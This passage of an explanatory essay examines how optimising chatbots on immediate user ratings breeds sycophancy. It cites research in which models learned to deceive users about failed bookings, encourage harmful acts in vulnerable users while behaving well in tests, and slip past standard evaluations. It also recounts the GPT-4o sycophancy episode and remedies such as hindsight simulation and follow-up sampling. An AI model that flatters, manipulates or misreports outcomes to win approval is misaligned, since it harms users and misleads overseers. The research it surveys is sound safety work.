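This can happen on a larger scale when people hand AI-written work to others. Platformer, a technology news site, describes a study by the software company Workday in which extra time spent reviewing AI-generated content offset much of the time employees said they had saved. It suggests that executives often pass the material down to subordinates, who have to correct it.

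Suppose AI saves a manager 30 minutes on a report, but five colleagues each spend 10 extra minutes working out what it means. The manager gives the AI five stars for saving half an hour, which it did, but the company as a whole has lost 20 minutes. Even careful experiments can miss time that other people lose. METR's first trial counted the time developers spent revising their code after a colleague reviewed it, but not the time the colleague spent reviewing.

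The same gap exists in personal advice. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people whom a chatbot had supported in a dispute were less willing to apologise or make amends than people it had criticised. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their agreeable chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other chatbots' advice. But in a further experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the agreeable chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's point of view less.

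The results may differ partly because Ibrahim and colleagues compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one rather than a critical one, and asked people what they thought about the dispute rather than what they intended to do. So a flattering chatbot probably helps the other person less than a critical one does, but it is unclear whether it also helps less than a neutral one.

The evidence on personal relationships comes almost entirely from the person who talked to the chatbot. None of these experiments asked the friend or partner whether they had received an apology, or whether the friendship had got worse. In the donation experiment, however, the researchers could count what the charity would receive. If AI advice did reduce the average gift by £4.60, the charity would lose that amount per winner, and the donors would still have rated the adviser as excellent.

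## What happened when immediate ratings steered training and release

Biased ratings do limited damage if they are only reported, but the bias changes how a chatbot behaves once a developer trains it on those ratings or uses them to decide which version to release.

Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 10% of its answers, and users give a thumbs-up to 84% of flattering answers and 80% of plain ones. The flattery raises overall approval by only 0.4 points. Suppose also that each round of training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to its thumbs-up rate. The odds of flattery then grow by 5% a round, because 84/80 = 1.05. After 50 rounds the chatbot flatters in 56% of its answers, and after 100 rounds in 94%. The developer sees approval rise slowly from 80.4% to 83.7%, which looks like steady improvement.

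Developers usually combine user ratings with other rewards, which can hold flattery back. Suppose another reward, for accuracy and good judgement, gives plain answers 0.80 and flattering ones 0.78. If thumbs have weight *w* and the other reward has weight 1 − *w*, the advantage of flattery is

0.04*w* − 0.02(1 − *w*) = 0.06*w* − 0.02.

This is negative when *w* is below one-third and positive when *w* is above it. Raising the weight on thumbs only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.40, would turn training that reduces flattery into training that increases it.

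### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran this kind of loop with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. After each batch of conversations, they trained the chatbot towards highly rated replies and away from poorly rated ones, then repeated the process with the new version.

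| Setting | What raised the rating | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the user |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | No mention of the failure | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about trying something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and having a good time at first | Leave out the dangers |
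| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. The booking failure is a case of partial observability, because the user couldn't see the error. The smoking case depends more on the setup, which the researchers call unrealistic.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users susceptible, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give those users harmful encouragement and behave well with the rest. Suppose harmful encouragement adds 0.5 to a susceptible user's rating and subtracts 0.5 from anyone else's. Giving it to everyone would lower the average rating by 0.48, but giving it only to the susceptible 2% would raise the average by 0.01. Training can therefore favour harming a small group even when most users would object.

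The chatbot could identify the susceptible users from background notes, many of which implied that the users were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The result held when the notes did not reveal this directly. Real users also disclose a lot about themselves in conversation. A model usually has no information about the paid evaluator who will judge its answer, so training on evaluators' ratings tends to produce only tricks that work on evaluators in general.

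Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot replaced one form of deception with another. It stopped lying about the booking and learned to discourage the user from making one, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

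Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores matched the original model's. Adding safety examples improved some scores without fixing the behaviour in the therapy setting. A test will not trigger the harmful behaviour if it never imitates a susceptible user.

The experiments show what such training can produce, but not how often it would do so in a real product. The researchers picked settings where they expected bad behaviour and wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward it. They found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are also small and old now. For evidence from real people, they cited the study by Wen and colleagues, whose training setup later drew serious criticism.

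### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months after that paper, a real product went wrong, and ratings from real users were one factor. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, every few months using rewards for several qualities, including correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. For the April update, it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also made other changes, including some to memory and the use of fresher data.

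Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs reward had probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have needed to train versions that each left out one change, and its account describes no such experiment.

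The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release checked mainly for direct harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the test results and user feedback were favourable, and later said that this was the wrong decision.

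Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give more detail in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that included interviews with over 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had built many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. Users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH did too much to prolong conversations and validate users.

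The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI said its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

The user tests were also a poor check on the thumbs reward, because they measured success partly by thumbs ratings. If training had made the model more flattering because users reward flattery, the same preference would have raised its test results. The expert testers judged the model against OpenAI's written principles for model behaviour, so they had a better chance of noticing the flattery.

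OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Users complained right away about absurd praise. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The complaints don't prove that the test users disliked the update. Most people may have enjoyed it while a vocal minority found it ridiculous. People may also enjoy praise in one answer but find it irritating after twenty.

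Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the version OpenAI restored, which dated from late March, was sycophantic too. The company kept it because it had improved at maths, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it can't account for most of a problem that lasted months, and the cases alone don't show that any version caused the crises.

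### What OpenAI did afterwards

In its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a longer account on 2 May, it promised to change how it approves releases. Problems with personality, deception or reliability could now block a launch even if user tests looked good. OpenAI would also add sycophancy tests, take hands-on testing more seriously and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

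By August, according to OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, instead of asking only whether users liked an answer in the moment. It said it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do than about how long they stayed. But it still tracked whether they returned each day, week or month, reasoning that people come back to a useful product. HH had reportedly done well on daily returns, so that measure would have favoured the version OpenAI withdrew.

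Thumbs ratings were only one source of user feedback for GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites Wall Street Journal reporting that OpenAI also trained updates on users' choices in millions of side-by-side comparisons. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, ziyunli's summary of a Journal article, says early versions trained heavily on user signals had improved little on internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning. It adds that engineers kept using the signals because people liked the results, even though some staff warned that overuse could make the model unsafe.

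That popularity made GPT-4o hard to withdraw. OpenAI tried to replace it with GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying subscribers after an outcry and retired it only in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI considered users' fondness for GPT-4o's warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let people choose a friendlier style. Such a setting lets users ask for warmth directly, so the developer doesn't have to guess from their clicks whether they wanted warmth, agreement or a correct answer.

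OpenAI now also measures the behaviour itself. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, the company reported that GPT-5 had reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds. By October 2026, over 80 licensed experts had helped it build a test of how models respond to mental-health concerns. Outside researchers also found newer models safer. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

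### Thumbs-up for conversations that could mislead

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that the incentive isn't limited to ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues searched conversations with Claude for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would lead users to form false beliefs, adopt values that weren't really theirs or act against their own values. They measured risk rather than actual harm because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or does next.

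The table shows what counted as moderate or severe. The last column gives Anthropic's estimates from about 1.5 million ordinary conversations in December 2025.

| Kind of distortion | Moderate | Severe | How often severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude supports a questionable belief | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement | The user regularly asks Claude to settle right and wrong | The user hands over moral judgement systematically | 1 in 2,100 |
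| Action | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions across areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

One Claude model screened out conversations with negligible risk, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. That is a generous standard on a four-level scale, because a one-level error can be the difference between mild and moderate.

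The researchers then graded 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The rate was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion, and this pattern held across topics.

The low ratings from users who had already acted against their values are partly a result of the method, because the classifier often relied on users' regret to recognise the harm. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote for them, then said "it wasn't me". The classifier would probably miss a user who sent a similar message and never realised that it had damaged a friendship.

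The higher ratings don't prove that users preferred the risky behaviour. Users chose whether to leave a rating, and each rating covered a whole conversation, so a user might have rated it highly for something unrelated. No one saw how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who bring Claude a personal problem may also give higher ratings whatever it tells them.

Timing could also explain part of the gap. Risky conversations became more common in the data after May 2025, when approval of all conversations was also high. The monthly share of thumbs-up rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to between 81% and 84% in the second half of 2025. Because the comparison pools all months, risky conversations could look better liked even if users rated them the same as others in the same month. This effect alone could produce a gap of up to about four points, because the best months reached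 83.7%.

Users' preferences affect training only if the reward reflects them. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, another name for a reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts likely to draw disempowering replies from a chatbot, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then selected the answer that the preference model scored highest from larger and larger sets of these answers. The share of disempowering answers among those selected barely changed as the sets grew, whereas a strong preference for them would have raised it substantially. This preference model therefore neither strongly encouraged the behaviour nor corrected it.

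That is milder than what Williams and colleagues found, but the tests differ. Williams and colleagues trained their chatbot over many rounds on raw, simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while Sharma and colleagues only selected among answers from a finished model.

Some of the answers that counted as disempowering look quite helpful. In one example, a tired user with a work deadline hasn't eaten by 1 pm and asks the AI to decide what they should do. The "disempowering" answer firmly tells them to stop and eat, then work for 45 minutes. The alternative gives nearly the same advice but leaves the choice to the user. The preference model rated the firm answer higher, and the user might reasonably do the same.

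### Ratings as an alarm

OpenAI still defends the thumbs-down as a useful signal because it usually means something went wrong. In the GPT-4o episode, users noticed a fault within two days that the company's tests had missed, which supports the broader case for listening to them. Dropping user ratings wouldn't remove the incentive to please the rater. Williams and colleagues point out that paid evaluators and AI judges also have limited knowledge and weaknesses that training can exploit.

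A developer can instead use ratings to find problems, without trying to raise the ratings through training or release decisions. Suppose 5,000 of a chatbot's 100,000 answers contain a serious fault. Users give a thumbs-down to 4% of the faulty answers and 0.1% of the others, which makes 200 justified complaints and 95 unjustified ones. A reviewer who reads all 295 will find 200 faulty answers, compared with about 15 in the same number of randomly chosen answers. Because users don't flag the other 96% of faulty answers, the complaints can't show how common faults are.

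If the developer trains the chatbot to avoid thumbs-down, their number can fall without the chatbot having fewer faults. Suppose the chatbot learns to hide half its faults so well that users rate those answers like good ones. Thumbs-down then drop from 295 to about 198, even though all 5,000 faults remain.

When complaints serve as an alarm, the developer has to find out what caused them. If the cause was a broken booking tool, engineers would repair it and check that it now makes bookings, rather than count the repair as a success just because complaints had fallen. Developers can also turn the conversations into a permanent test, so the next version has to handle the same situation.

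Even when ratings are kept out of training, they can favour flattery if they determine which version is released. Suppose a developer builds five equally useful chatbots that differ only in how much they flatter, then releases the one with the most thumbs-up. The developer has selected for flattery even though none of the chatbots was trained on ratings. To avoid this, the developer could let a drop in ratings delay a release but require other evidence to approve one.

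Chatbots can adapt to other safeguards too. Williams and colleagues filtered out harmful conversations as part of training, so the filter also shaped what the chatbot learned. A chatbot can't adapt to a separate check that never affects training, but developers will gradually weaken even that check if they keep revising a model until it passes.

An alarm based on thumbs-down ratings will rarely detect flattery, because flattered users tend to be pleased. A sudden rise in thumbs-up ratings is therefore also worth investigating, particularly in conversations about relationships or health. Reviewers would need to read some unrated conversations too, since most users never click either button.

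Users will sometimes complain when a developer has made a chatbot safer. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users said it was colder and felt they had lost a friend, although psychiatrists who compared the two found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. A developer who ignored those complaints would have missed that some people were grieving, but treating them as proof of a fault might have led it to bring back GPT-4o's flattery.

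## Asking later, simulating the outcome and correcting the estimate

A developer that stops training on thumbs-up clicks still needs to know whether its chatbot helps people. It can ask users again once they have seen the result, show raters a simulated result before they judge, or keep the immediate ratings and measure how far off their average is. Follow-ups are slow and some users don't respond, an inaccurate simulator can mislead raters, and correcting the average still requires some follow-ups.

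### Follow-ups by date and by event

A scheduled follow-up goes out after a fixed delay, such as eight days after a chat about laptops. It is easy to run and reaches users whether or not they bought anything. But no single delay suits everyone, since some laptops arrive late and a user who asked for a recipe knew the result that evening.

An event-triggered follow-up, such as one sent after a delivery notice, is better timed but misses users who never trigger it. Suppose 1,000 people ask about laptops. Of the 400 who order online and get a delivery notice, 80% end up with a suitable laptop. Of the 600 who buy in a shop or give up, 50% do. A survey triggered by delivery notices would give an estimate of 80%, when the true figure is 62%. The developer can avoid this by asking each user at the event or after 14 days, whichever comes first.

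Triggers also miss events. BITE, the browser extension that Gebreegziabher and colleagues used to collect second ratings, could read emails only in Gmail and couldn't access chats on users' phones. To protect privacy, it sorted conversations by topic with a locally hosted language model. That model chose the right topic for 77% of 200 test conversations, and a chat with the wrong label may never get a follow-up.

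### Dropout, attribution and privacy

People whose laptop disappointed them may have stopped using the chatbot, so a question inside the app won't reach them. If success affects whether people answer, the average of the later answers has the same nonresponse bias as an average of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Even a complete follow-up may not show what the chatbot contributed, since some users would have found a suitable laptop anyway. BITE asked users in its follow-up whether the conversation had influenced their decision, but they could only guess. Measuring the chatbot's effect requires a randomly chosen group that doesn't use it, as in the donation experiment. Comparing two versions of the chatbot doesn't require this group, because if the developer assigns users to the versions at random, both groups would have done about equally well without help.

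Linking a chat to a later purchase can also reveal a lot about the user. BITE kept a record of visited sites, page titles and times on the user's own computer. When a follow-up appeared, it asked permission to share only the activity between the chat and the email. Most participants were comfortable with this, but three of the eight wanted finer control, such as approving individual pages. Asking when the follow-up appears makes the request easier to understand, though people with sensitive purchases may be the most likely to refuse. A developer that only needs to know whether the user kept the laptop can ask that without collecting any browsing history.

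### Judging advice by its result

*Hindsight bias* can lead people to judge a sound decision by its bad result. Suppose a chatbot recommends a laptop with a 2% failure rate over a similar one with a 10% failure rate. The advice is good, but a buyer whose laptop fails may give it one star. Psychologists often call this outcome bias and reserve "hindsight bias" for the feeling of having known the result all along. That feeling contributes to outcome bias, because a buyer who thinks the fault was predictable will blame the chatbot for missing it.

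Over many buyers, this kind of bad luck mostly averages out, and the more reliable laptop still gets better ratings. Averaging doesn't help when a rare loss is too large for the rating scale to reflect. Suppose a chatbot tells travellers to skip medical insurance. Ninety-nine out of 100 save $50 and rate the advice 5, while one gets a $50,000 hospital bill and rates it 1. The average is 4.96. If another chatbot recommends the insurance, the 99 who never needed it might rate the advice 4 and the one who did might rate it 5, for an average of 4.01. Skipping insurance saves each traveller $50 but costs an average of $500 in hospital bills, yet the advice to skip it gets much higher ratings in hindsight.

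To separate the quality of the advice from luck, the developer can ask users what happened and ask evaluators whether the advice was sensible. The evaluators should see what the chatbot knew at the time, but not the result. Luck mattered less in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues because the chatbot already had the list of product features. Buyers who lowered their ratings after learning that a feature was missing were usually reacting to bad information rather than bad luck.

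### Training on simulated outcomes

Training takes thousands of comparisons, and a developer can't reasonably let thousands of people buy the wrong laptop to collect them. Liang and colleagues proposed *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), in which raters see a simulated outcome before they give feedback.

Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the chatbot has influenced that prediction. The *foresight value* is how good the user expects the result to be:

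*V*(foresight) = Σ *b*(*s*) *U*(*s*).

Here *s* runs over the possible facts, such as the laptop having a touchscreen or not. *b*(*s*) is the probability that the user gives each possibility after the chat, and *U*(*s*) is how well the user's decision would turn out if it were true. The *hindsight value* replaces the user's beliefs with those of a simulator, or *world model*, that hasn't read the chat:

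*V*(hindsight) = Σ *W*(*s*) *U*(*s*).

Suppose the shop's listing doesn't mention a touchscreen, and 30% of such laptops have one. The chatbot says this one does, so the buyer is 90% sure and orders it. A laptop with a touchscreen is worth 1 to the buyer and one without is worth −1. The foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while the hindsight value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If the chatbot had admitted not knowing, the buyer would have bought nothing, which is worth 0 on both measures. Immediate feedback therefore rewards the false claim and hindsight feedback rewards the admission, because exaggerating can raise *b* but not *W*.

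In the researchers' shopping task, the chatbot had a table with the prices and eight features of three products. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played a customer who needed one particular feature but couldn't see the table. The customer talked to a chatbot and decided which product to buy, if any. For ordinary RLHF, the simulated customer compared two such conversations and picked the more satisfying service. For RLHS, the customer learned how the purchase had turned out before comparing them. The researchers trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 comparisons for each task.

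Trained with one standard method, Llama-2-7B gave its simulated customers an average utility of −0.71 after immediate feedback and 0.18 after hindsight feedback. Hindsight feedback also did better in tasks about choosing restaurants and online courses. Some of the benefit carried over to questions unrelated to shopping. On tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before the extra training, 0.43 after immediate feedback and 0.50 after hindsight feedback.

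### The study with 200 people

Simulated customers gave all the ratings during training. In the experiment with 200 real people, half the participants used each of the two chatbots, both versions of Llama-3-8B. The table adds utility and regret to the ratings reported earlier.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
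| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The researchers measured regret by letting buyers keep or return the item. *True utility* is the purchase score described earlier: −1 for an unsuitable item, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable item, with a lower score if the buyer overpaid.

If everyone had bought something and nobody had overpaid, a utility of −0.16 would mean that 42% got a suitable item, and 0.43 would mean that about 72% did. The researchers chose to count an unsuitable purchase as exactly as bad as a perfect one is good, but someone who can return a laptop for free might mind an unsuitable one much less.

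The gap in utility is too large to attribute to chance among these participants, but they saw only ten shopping scenarios, so it may be larger or smaller for other products. They chose from set actions, such as asking about the price, and read answers the chatbot had written in advance. In a free conversation, a suspicious buyer could have asked it more probing questions. Both models are several years old and much weaker than current ones. The incentive to exaggerate doesn't depend on a model's age, but the study can't show how strongly a current model would respond to it.

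### How good the simulator has to be

The simulated customer in RLHS has to behave like a real one. Liang and colleagues checked this with ten scenarios, in each of which 30 people chose between two shops. The language model picked the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. However, a simulator that agreed with the majority only 70% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about once in 35 attempts. The majority choice also doesn't show how much the 30 people disagreed.

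The world model has to predict the results of decisions too. When the researchers used Llama-2-7B as its own world model instead of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But the model only had to predict whether a product had a certain feature, which is much easier than predicting whether someone will regret leaving a job.

Liang and colleagues point out that the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the user's beliefs, even if the world model is inaccurate, but the world model's errors can still reward bad advice. If it gave the laptop in the earlier example a 60% chance of having a touchscreen, the hindsight value would be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the false claim would again score higher than the honest answer. A chatbot trained this way for long enough might learn to recommend whatever the world model overrates.

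The simulation also has to include what the user missed. In one of the paper's examples, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight recommended one for $950 and claimed it was the only suitable option, although another suitable one cost $770. During training, customers had learned only about the product they bought, so they had no reason to rate the chatbot lower for hiding a cheaper one. The researchers also tried showing simulated customers all the information, which solves this problem but requires a simulator that knows about every alternative.

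*Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) later tested parts of the approach by simulating the consequences of a model's advice and letting the model revise it. In a case modelled on Volkswagen's emissions scandal, the first answer missed the danger of cheating on emissions tests, while the revised one warned of the legal and reputational risks. The researchers removed names and dates so that the model wouldn't simply recall the scandal. But they chose a case they knew had ended badly, so this example can't show how often the simulator would warn against harmless plans.

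*Augur* (2026) compared models' verdicts on 50 product and policy decisions with and without a simulation of how people would react. The simulation raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 46% to 66% but slightly lowered Opus's, which was 84% without it. The average gain was below the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Simulated outcomes may therefore help most when the rater would otherwise judge badly.

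*Bias Cascade* (2026) suggests that simulating people is harder than knowing facts about them. When language models simulated how various influences affect behaviour, they got the direction right 49% to 66% of the time and reversed it 21% to 35% of the time. The best model, GLM-5.3, did much better when it judged the direction of the same kind of effect without simulating it. Current simulators can probably check a laptop's features against a table, but they may not be able to predict how a month of flattery will affect a friendship.

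### When a rating can stand in for an outcome

A *surrogate* is a quick measurement used in place of an outcome that is slow or costly to observe. In cancer trials, for example, tumour size can stand in for survival. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard for surrogates in 1989. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a test for a difference between treatments on the surrogate must also be a valid test for a difference on the real outcome. The most demanding condition is that the surrogate accounts for the treatment's whole effect. For a chatbot, this means

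P(outcome | rating, chatbot) = P(outcome | rating).

Once the developer knows the rating, knowing which chatbot received it should not help predict the outcome. For example, conversations rated five stars must succeed equally often for both chatbots.

The immediate ratings collected by Liang and colleagues fail this test. They differed by only 0.05 points, while true utility differed by 0.59 in the opposite direction. If utility were a linear function of the rating alone, one extra star would lower utility by almost 12 points, on a scale that spans only 2.

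A surrogate can also work for one kind of change and fail for another, as *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* notes about medical treatments. Ratings might correctly show that fixing a broken search tool helped users, but miss the harm from training the chatbot to exaggerate. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. One difficulty is that no finite study can prove that a surrogate captures the whole effect.

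Several quick measurements may work better than one. A *surrogate index* combines them into a prediction of the later outcome, using past cases where both the measurements and the outcome are known. A shop could use the immediate rating, repeated questions and early returns to predict whether buyers will still be satisfied after six months. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a job-training programme in California. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of an estimate from the actual nine-year results.

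*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind the method. First, no unmeasured factor may influence both who gets the treatment and their outcome. Random assignment ensures this. Second, the quick measurements must together capture the treatment's whole effect, as Prentice required. Third, they must predict the outcome in the new experiment as they did in the old data. If a developer builds an index from an honest chatbot's sessions and applies it to one that exaggerates, the last two assumptions can both fail.

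Technology companies face the same problem when they use a week of clicks to predict whether people will still be using a product months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities had learned about this problem. Most thought short- and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

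The exceptions are more worrying for chatbots, because reversals were more common for changes to content quality. When Facebook switched off its measures against clickbait and similar material for some users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Flattery might follow the same pattern, although the report includes no test of this. Most of its evidence is also about activity and revenue, not whether the product benefited users.

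A surrogate can stop predicting the long-term outcome once a company tries to increase it. One specialist gave the example of a platform where people who are active after 7 days also tend to be active after 60. The platform notices this and sends everyone a notification every seventh day. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer predicts much about day 60. The group concluded that a company can't validate a surrogate index without running at least some long experiments.

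### Following up a random subsample

A developer doesn't have to follow up every session to correct a biased average. In *two-phase sampling*, it collects a cheap measurement for every session and the real outcome for a random subsample. The difference between the two in the subsample shows how far off the cheap measurement is:

estimate = average prediction for all sessions + average of (outcome − prediction) in the subsample.

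Suppose a model predicts success in 80% of a shopping chatbot's 10,000 sessions. The developer follows up on 500 random sessions and finds that their actual success rate is 15 percentage points lower than the model predicted. The corrected estimate is 80 − 15 = 65%.

The predictions can be badly wrong without biasing this estimate. If the model's predictions were 10 points higher for every session, the first term would rise to 90%, the average gap would widen to −25 points, and the estimate would still be 65%.

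Most sessions have no user rating, so ratings can't serve directly as the predictions. The developer needs a model that estimates every session's probability of success from the transcript, the user's later behaviour and any rating. Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2025), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, say that predictions have an advantage over surrogates collected from people because a prediction is never missing.

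The uncertainty comes mainly from how much the gap varies between sessions. If its standard deviation is 0.4, the standard error is

0.4 / √500 ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 61.5% to 68.5%. Averaging the 10,000 predictions adds a little more uncertainty if the developer wants to generalise to future sessions, but far less than the follow-ups do.

The calculation assumes that the 500 answers come from a random sample. Suppose the developer emails 5,000 users and 500 reply, of whom 65% were successful. Without assumptions about the users who didn't reply, the success rate among all 5,000 could be anywhere from 6.5% to 96.5%. If the developer instead invites 700 users and sends enough reminders to get 500 replies, with the same 65% success rate, the range narrows to between 46% and 75%. The standard error is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show this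 difference.

### Why weak ratings save little work

Without the predictions, the developer could report the average outcome from the 500 follow-ups. At a success rate of 65%, individual outcomes have a standard deviation of √(0.65 × 0.35), or 0.48, so the standard error would be 2.1 points instead of 1.8. Matching the corrected estimate's precision would take about 710 follow-ups, about 210 more than with the predictions.

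The number of follow-ups saved depends on *R*², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, say that *n* follow-ups with predictions are roughly equivalent to *n*/(1 − *R*²) without them. If the predictions are on the right scale, *R*² is the square of their correlation with the outcome.

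| Correlation between prediction and outcome | *R*² | Follow-ups needed to match 500 without predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 480 |
| 0.32 | 0.10 | 450 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 375 |
| 0.71 | 0.50 | 250 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 95 |

A correlation of 0.20 would therefore save only 20 follow-ups out of 500. Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 questions from two large US surveys, using people's backgrounds to predict their answers. The best predictions improved the estimates as much as adding 7% to 12% more respondents would have, and predictions from language models helped less. A model that reads a whole transcript might do better, but in the study by Liang and colleagues, immediate ratings of the chatbot trained on such ratings had no significant correlation with utility, so ratings like those would save almost no follow-ups.

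Noise in the follow-up answers also limits how much simulation can reduce the number needed. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) combined automatic scores with human judgements of summaries and answers, which reduced the number of judgements needed by only 7% to 13%. For the overall quality of summaries, people's judgements of the same text varied as much as the quality of the texts did, so even a perfect automatic score could only have halved the number of judgements. The noise fell to about a third when they measured how much people edited a summary to improve it, instead of asking for a rating. A developer may likewise learn more from asking "Did you return the laptop?" than "How satisfied are you now?"

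### Prediction-powered inference

Machine-learning researchers introduced this kind of correction in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference*. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that, for an average, it is the formula survey statisticians published in 1976. Work on prediction-powered inference has extended the formula to other quantities and made the software easier to use. Survey statistics also offers guidance on choosing the subsample, such as following up more sessions of the kinds where the prediction errors vary most and weighting the results accordingly.

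A version from both fields lets the developer decide how much to rely on the predictions:

estimate = average outcome in the subsample + λ × (average prediction for all sessions − average prediction in the subsample).

Setting λ = 1 gives the formula above, and setting λ = 0 ignores the predictions. The best value is the covariance of outcome and prediction divided by the variance of the prediction, so it shrinks towards zero when the predictions are uninformative. Ji and colleagues also use the follow-ups to recalibrate the predictions, for example separately for each group of users. They prove that with enough data, this does at least as well as using the follow-ups alone.

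The correction can fail if the developer trains the prediction model on the same follow-ups that it uses to calculate the correction. A model that memorised all 500 outcomes would show no gap in the subsample, however wrong it was about the other 9,500 sessions. The usual solution is to split the follow-ups, train on one part and measure the gap on the other, then swap the parts. *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) develops a way to calculate the uncertainty when a developer trains on part of the sample and runs the procedure only once.

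Each chatbot also needs its own correction. Suppose the model predicts 80% success for chatbot A and 79% for chatbot B, when the true rates are 65% and 78%. The predictions are too high by 15 points and 1 point. If the developer pools equal numbers of follow-ups, it subtracts the average gap of 8 points from both predictions and gets 72% for A and 71% for B. A then seems slightly better, although B's true rate is 13 points higher. Mozer shows that more follow-ups don't reduce the error from pooling. Measuring the gap separately for each chatbot removes it.

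### A protocol for one shopping chatbot

The three remedies can be used together, with a simulated outcome as the prediction and real follow-ups to correct the simulator's errors. A developer comparing two versions of a shopping chatbot could proceed as follows.

1. **Define success before collecting data.** For example, 14 days after the chat, the user has a product that meets the stated requirement and plans to keep it. This covers people who bought elsewhere or bought nothing.

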